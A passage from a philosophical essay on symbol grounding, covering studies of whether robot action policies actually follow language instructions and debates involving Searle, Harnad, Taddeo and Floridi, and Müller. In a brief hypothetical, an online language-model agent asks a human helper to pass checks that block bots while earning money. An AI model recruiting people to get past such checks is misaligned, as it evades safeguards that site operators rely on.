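| | FastWAM | 0% | 95.0% | 0% |
| | LingBot-VA | 1.3% | 84.4% | 2% |
| Jiang and colleagues, real robots | π0.5 | 5.8% | 74.2% | 7% |
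| | GR00T N1.7 | 3.3% | 90.8% | 4% |

The two simulation results for π0.5 differ a good deal, which suggests that training and testing details matter as well as the policy's design. But in all these tests, the policy's behavior followed the words in fewer than half of the completed tasks.

The policies do respond to language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success at the usual task fell from 98 to 65 percent in scenes that reveal the target, and from 98 to 12 percent where one scene goes with many goals. A simple classifier could also identify the newly requested object from the policies' internal activity with high accuracy, even though the request seldom determined where the arm went.

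Under Coelho Mollo and Millière's second condition, a state that carries information about the instruction represents the requested object for the robot only if training preserved the state for that purpose. In scenes that always come with the same task, using the word does not make the robot more successful, so further training on those scenes does not teach the policy to act on it. Information that a researcher can read out of a network may therefore have no function in that network.

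Other tests show that some policies depend little on the object named. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a policy told to pick up salad dressing made nearly the same movements when given a string of random letters instead. When the researchers removed the bottle, the policy grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood. The familiar scene triggered this movement, so it does not count as talk about an absent thing. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff (2026) found that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 react little when an instruction names an object that is not there, but strongly when its direction words change.

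In the scenes with one usual task, the scene itself guides the policy's action, so the object's name is not even an effective index. The scene has occurred with that action as regularly as the name has. In the scenes with ten goals, the words do guide the action, but a whole sentence could still work as a label for one practiced routine. A paraphrase can share that label if the language network gives both sentences similar vectors. To show that the policy combines words, researchers have to test it on instructions it has not practiced in that scene.

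In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) varied the objects and destinations in π0.5's instructions but left the table unchanged. The policy at first completed none of the new tasks. Training on one such task raised its success rate to 90 percent, but training on many at once raised it only to 28 percent. The policy could learn another routine much more easily than a general way of using the words. Another remedy, from *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), needs no further training. The robot's controller computes one movement with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. This improved π0.5's language grounding by 9.7 percent, so the words had some influence that the controller could amplify.

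*π0.7* (2026) describes a newer policy that does better on this kind of test. The studies in the table did not include this policy, which is the successor to π0.5 and π0.6 from the company Physical Intelligence. Its training data show robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but never the reverse. The developers asked the robot to do the reverse. They also told it to put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin, against everything in its recordings. The earlier models struggled with both tasks, and π0.7 did significantly better. It also handled requests such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate".

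The instruction to move food from the microwave to the fridge uses the same words as the practiced instruction but in different roles, like the reversible requests in Kanzi's test. A robot that had only linked "fridge" and "microwave" with the usual sequence of movements would repeat that sequence. Success is therefore evidence that relations between words can now control a robot's actions. On this task, though, π0.7 needed an image generator to turn the instruction into pictures of the result it should aim for. The generator had learned from images and text on the web, so the knowledge of how the words combine came largely from outside the robot's own experience.

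The links between words and action also remain uneven. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) reports 295 trials on real robots in which only the instruction identified the right object or destination. The policy was weakest with words for order, such as "second from the left", which were also the rarest kind in its training data. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) separates instructions about what to do from instructions about how to do it, such as where to grip an object or which path to take. Instructions about how to act generally did not improve success, and frequent ones made the robots substantially worse.

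## How far grounding can go: the arguments

Better training may well stop a robot from grasping at the spot where the salad dressing usually stands. But some philosophers think that even a robot that followed every instruction would mean nothing by its words.

### The Chinese room and the robot reply

The man in Searle's Chinese room matches Chinese characters to other characters so well that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. One answer, the *robot reply*, is to give the room a body. If the room took input from cameras and microphones, and its output moved an arm, its use of the character for "ball" would depend on balls. Searle replied that the cameras and microphones supply "just more Chinese". Their signals reach the man as more strings he can't read, and he doesn't know that some of his answers move an arm.

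Müller finds two arguments in Searle. One infers from the man's ignorance that the whole system of man, rule books and cameras understands no Chinese. This doesn't follow, since a system can have abilities that its parts lack. The main argument does without this step:

1. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough to acquire meaning.
2. A computer only manipulates symbols by their form.
3. Therefore, a computer will not acquire meaning.

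"Symbol" is used here in its computational sense. The robot reply can accept both premises and deny that the conclusion applies to robots, because a robot is more than a computer. Its camera turns light into numbers and its gripper turns numbers into pressure on a ball, and neither step manipulates symbols by their form. The man in the room has no access to either step, because he sits between the camera and the gripper.

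The cameras and the arm also limit what the characters can be about. Without them, a reader could interpret the room's strings as being about anything with the right structure, just as the similarities among "cat", "dog" and "truck" could equally represent the distances between three towns. Once a certain string regularly sends the arm to balls, the reader can no longer interpret the strings so freely.

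This does not show that anyone in the room understands Chinese, which was Searle's concern. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Searle leaves "understanding" unexplained, whereas Harnad asks how a machine's symbols can have meaning whether or not the machine understands them. The robot reply is a good start on linking words to objects but a weak answer to Searle. The thought experiment grants the room a perfect symbol system, so that part is not in dispute.

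### Meaning with nothing built in

Even if a robot uses its camera to connect the word "ball" with balls, an engineer chose the training images and decided which answers were right, so the meaning may have come from the engineer. To rule this out, Taddeo and Floridi (2005) propose the *zero semantic commitment condition* in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*. Under this condition, a solution to the grounding problem must not assume that the agent has built-in meanings or that someone who already has meanings supplies them. The agent may have its own sensors, programs and learning methods, as long as none of these already involves meaning.

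Taddeo and Floridi examine eight proposed solutions and conclude that none meets the condition. To test Harnad's solution, they imagine a robot with a camera that must form the category "quadruped animal". If its neural network learns from selected examples with feedback, the people who chose the examples have supplied the category. If the network sorts images without being told the answers, engineers must still have built in a bias toward certain features, and someone has to check whether the resulting groups make sense.

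This argument is weakest where it requires a checker. People need to check the groups only if people will use them. Selection checks the groups that Cangelosi's foragers form, because organisms that sort mushrooms badly leave fewer offspring.

However, the foragers have a fixed reward, because Cangelosi and Parisi decided which mushrooms would give energy. This energy is only a number and doesn't represent anything, but it makes one way of sorting mushrooms better than another. Müller observes that Floridi counts any such standard of success as a violation of the condition. On that reading, every agent that learns from a reward violates the condition, whatever it learns.

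A narrower reading would be more useful. Suppose one agent gets a point whenever it says "ball" in front of a ball. The reward rule already pairs the word with the object, so training just copies that pairing into the agent. A second agent gets points only for food, and learns to use a signal because doing so helps it find food. Engineers fixed both rewards, but only the first assumes the link between word and object that needs explaining.

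People would also fail the strict reading, because evolution gives a baby hunger, pain and brain cells that detect edges, and the baby learns words from parents who already speak. Müller objects that the evolution of meaning involves innate and external resources, so the condition seems to exclude one real question, how a species could come to have meanings. Taddeo and Floridi can reply that natural selection has no meanings to pass on, and they allow an agent's abilities to evolve.

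That reply works for inheritance but not for upbringing, because parents, like engineers, know what their words mean. The condition is reasonable for a theory of how meaning first arose, since an explanation that relied on a fluent teacher would be circular. But it is a poor test of whether a particular agent's words are grounded, because children learn their words from other people and those words are still grounded.

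### A robot that names its own movements

Taddeo and Floridi (2007), in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, offer a proposal of their own that is meant to satisfy the condition. They call it *action-based semantics* and illustrate it with FOTOC, an imaginary robot that moves around a laboratory. FOTOC consists of two machines. The first senses and acts, and each kind of action puts it in a particular internal state. The second reads that state, picks an arbitrary symbol that it has not used before, and stores the two together. When a similar state recurs, it uses the stored symbol again. If *e* is the robot's interaction with its surroundings, then:

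state = *f*(*e*)

symbol = *g*(state) = *g*(*f*(*e*))

The first machine may be unable to distinguish a left turn of 15 degrees from one of 30 degrees, so both produce the same state. The second machine makes even coarser distinctions. It may use one symbol for both left and right turns, which an observer could translate as "turning". The symbol means the internal state and, through it, the action. No teacher takes part, and the purpose of the action doesn't affect the meaning.

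FOTOC also has to learn to reuse its symbols consistently. Taddeo and Floridi suggest that it could do this through Hebb's rule, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together. They imagine a population of such robots evolving in surroundings that give more energy to robots with stable pairings. Later, the robots exchange symbols while three kinds of predator hunt them, and those that hide at the right signal are more likely to survive and reproduce. This is a scenario, not an experiment, and is meant only to show that such a development is possible.

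Müller answers with a dilemma. If FOTOC has no goals, nothing it does counts as success or failure, and its states mean no more than a sunflower's movement toward the sun. If it has goals, they are either built in or supplied from outside, which violates the condition by Floridi's own standard. Taddeo and Floridi say the robots merely adapt to whatever bias their surroundings contain, without a programmer's supervision. But in a simulation the programmer also writes the surroundings, so this only moves the reward to another part of the program.

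FOTOC's first symbols also cannot be wrong. Taddeo and Floridi say that an action determines the meaning even if the robot performs it at random or incorrectly. If FOTOC turns left by mistake, its symbol for turning left is still the right one. Mistakes become possible only once there are predators, because a robot that opens its mouth at the signal for hiding may not survive. These robots have something to gain or lose, so the theory now relies on the goals it was meant to exclude.

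At best, the proposal explains how symbols could become linked to an agent's actions and perceptions, but not how the symbols could form a system. "Turning" covers left and right turns only because the second machine cannot tell them apart. FOTOC has no words for "left" and "right" that it could relate to "turning".

### Which problem remains unsolved

Seven years after Steels announced that the grounding problem had been solved, Bringsjord (2015), in *The symbol grounding problem ... remains unsolved*, took the opposite view. Müller's paper appeared in the same journal issue and suggests how both verdicts could be right, because it finds at least five problems under the one name:

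1. If thinking is computation over symbols, a thinker needs grounded symbols before it can start.
2. A system should produce meaningful symbols without having any goals.
3. A system needs the right settings to link words to kinds of objects.
4. Some species developed meaning, and researchers want to know how.
5. Engineers want to build a system with meaning from a formal computing device with sensors and motors.

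Müller thinks only the last two problems can be solved, and not by philosophers. He considers the second problem, his version of Taddeo and Floridi's, hopeless because a symbol can be right or wrong only for a system with goals.

Oddly, he leaves out the third problem, even though researchers have made the most progress on it, including with Vera's learners and Steels's color robots. Someone who calls the grounding problem unsolved may mean the fifth problem, and naming colors is far from solving that.

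The list omits relations between words, so an agent could solve the third problem and still have only a set of labels. Müller's "easy" problem, reproducing the abilities that go with meaning, is broader. People can combine words in new ways and talk about absent things, so an agent with the same abilities would need a symbol system as well as word–object links. But Müller doesn't list the abilities, so it is unclear when engineers would have solved the problem.

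In *Conceptual Inversion and the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Schweizer tries to dissolve the problem rather than solve it. He takes the difficulty of solving it as a sign that the assumptions behind it are incompatible, and he gives up the traditional view that mental states must have *intentionality*, or be about something. If he is right, nobody needs to explain how a machine could have intrinsic meaning, but engineers would still have to explain why one robot can carry out "push cup" the first time it hears the command and another cannot.

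### Whether words need a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that an agent could do without the cameras and motors that are usually added to ground its words. They define intelligence as having motivation, being able to predict, understanding causes and learning from experience. Language models can predict without grounding, but the other three require it, in their view, because an agent needs to tell good states from bad ones and find out what its actions change. They argue that none of the four requires a body, by which they mean a presence in the physical world, because an agent can also perceive and act in a digital environment.

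They imagine a language model that must earn a set amount of money online by a deadline. It sells code fixes and small programs, compares what each brings in, and asks a human helper to transfer money or pass checks that block bots. Its word "file" would be about something it can open and change, much like the file names in Newell and Simon's account of designation.

The word "apple" is harder for such an agent to ground. In the blog post *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad accepts that language can pass grounding from some words to others, but insists that grounding "cannot be indirect all the way down". The digital agent might meet this requirement, because it can act directly on files and prices. But nobody has shown that descriptions using words like "file" and "price" could ground "apple". Ma and Narayanan's argument therefore leaves open which words an agent without a body could ground.

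Their claim that learning requires grounding is also doubtful. They say that rewards must be grounded in real-world usefulness, but their examples of learning without a body include chess and Go programs, whose rewards come from the rules of the game. Either these programs count as grounded, which makes the requirement very weak, or an agent can learn from experience without grounding.

Ma and Narayanan also hold that having a body entails grounding. The robot policies that ignored the object named in their instructions are counterexamples, at least for the grounding of words.

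Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, lists grounding and embodiment separately among 23 requirements. Grounding is a causal tie between a representation and its referent, while embodiment concerns how bodily experience shapes the concepts an agent forms, so an agent could satisfy one requirement without the other. Bakshi argues that attaching an arm to a language model does not provide embodiment, because the robot's concepts of "cup" and "gently" still come largely from text and images on the web. Like Farkaš and colleagues, Bakshi objects that this approach reverses the order in which children learn.

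Bakshi supports the view that the body matters by citing patients who can still reason logically but make poor decisions because they have lost access to certain bodily signals. These patients grew up with bodies, so their difficulties do not show what a machine would need. Bakshi concedes that the evidence does not establish the strong claim that general intelligence is impossible without a body. The more moderate claim is that bodily experience provides cognitive structures that training on language alone cannot. Ma and Narayanan could accept much of this, since they admit that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition.

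Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, and use a thought experiment to separate reference from sensorimotor links. In it, millions of people receive a brain implant at birth, the *sensorigraph*, which records everything they perceive and every movement they make. Engineers train a network to predict how the recordings continue. The network would connect "ball" with the look of a ball and the movements of throwing one. But like a language model, it would have learned only from data that people produced through their own contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière see only a difference of degree between the two models, in how much information about the world their data contain.

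The thought experiment shows that recordings of bodily experience are not the same as contact with the world. But the network never acts, so the example cannot show that acting adds nothing. Roy's robot Ripley can reach for a cup and detect that it was wrong about the cup, which the network cannot do.

The arguments about bodies mostly concern word–object links, but the order of learning might also affect the symbol system. To test this, an experimenter could train two groups of identical robots, one on text first and then on movement, and the other on both together. If the second group were better at following instructions that combine familiar words in new ways, that would give some support to Bakshi's concern about the order.

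### Whether words need a living speaker

A stronger objection to robots is that they have bodies but no lives. Müller attributes it to Ezequiel Di Paolo, who holds that artificial systems have no desires because they do not have a life, and in particular not a precarious one. The enactive argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A word can be right or wrong for an agent only if something matters to the agent.
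2. Things matter only to a system that has to keep itself in existence and can fail to do so.
3. Present robots and programs are not systems of this kind.
4. Therefore, their words mean nothing to them.

Müller asked for whom the language games of Steels's robots are a success. The first premise answers this question, because an animal looking for food succeeds or fails regardless of what an observer thinks. The second premise is harder to defend. Ma and Narayanan point out that although all known intelligent agents are organisms, this does not prove that intelligence requires an organism. They regard survival as simply a difficult, long-term goal, and think a complex enough digital goal could replace it.

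An enactivist can reply that survival differs from other goals, because an animal that finds no food eventually dies, while an agent that misses its sales target keeps running. Ma and Narayanan's example does not address this, because they assume that computing power and energy are so plentiful that running the agent costs almost nothing. A more interesting case would be an agent that had to pay for its own server out of its earnings, since misunderstanding "price" could then get it shut down. If enactivists still denied that anything mattered to such an agent, they would have to explain what life contributes besides the risk of ceasing to exist.

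An agent's needs explain some words better than others. "Food" could clearly matter to a hungry agent, but it is harder to see how "triangle" could. Müller adds that plants have goals but no meanings, so being alive is not enough for meaning. Needs could make a word–object link matter to an agent, but they do not create relations between words. An agent with one signal for hunger and another for danger could still use both as indices.

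### Grounded words and felt meaning

Harnad's standard for a grounded machine is a robotic version of the Turing test. In Turing's test, a machine has to pass for a person in a written conversation. In the robotic version, it must also interact with the things that words refer to as well as people do, and remain indistinguishable from a person for a lifetime. This would test both the symbol system and the links between words and objects, because the robot would have to name a ball it sees today, talk about one it saw yesterday, and recognize an animal from a description.

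Harnad would count a robot's words as grounded if it passed the test, but he thinks the robot might still mean nothing by them. He takes the reason from Searle. A man who answers questions in English, and in Chinese by following rules, may answer equally well in both languages but feel that he understands only the English. For Harnad, to mean a sentence is roughly what it feels like to call to mind the things it is about, and a robot might pass the test without feeling anything.

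The argument infers from a difference in feeling that feeling is part of meaning, which is doubtful. The man in the room also cannot point to a ball when he reads the Chinese character for one, or translate the character into English. Lacking these abilities might be enough to explain why he doesn't understand Chinese, and a robot that passed the test would have them.

Critics can also say that Harnad has changed the question. A robot that passed his test would connect its words with things without anyone's help, which seems to be all he asked for in 1990. Requiring feeling as well raises the question of how a physical system can have experiences, which would arise even for a creature with no language.

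Harnad can reply that without feeling, there is nobody in the robot for whom the words could mean anything. This is a fair point if "meaning something to the robot" requires experience, but the phrase can also describe what the robot can do with its words, so the dispute is partly about how to use "meaning". Müller's "hard" problem also includes the experience of understanding, but he warns that if the problem of consciousness is badly posed, this one may be too. Müller and Harnad give similar practical advice. Müller recommends working on the easy problem, and a 2007 conference paper by Harnad and Scherzer recommends reaching the robotic Turing test first and worrying about feeling afterwards.

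If Harnad is right, passing the test would not prove that a robot was conscious, and failing would not prove that it wasn't, since a baby would fail too. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not treat reference as proof of a mind either. So if a machine's moral status depends on whether it can feel, we cannot determine that status just by showing that its words are grounded.

Bakshi concludes that a system whose symbols have no connection to the shared world cannot be a witness or a party to a contract, because the law has to identify particular people, objects and events over time. This requirement doesn't include feeling. When a robot testifies that "the blue car" went through a red light, the court needs to know that the robot's words refer to the right car, whether or not seeing blue feels like anything to the robot.
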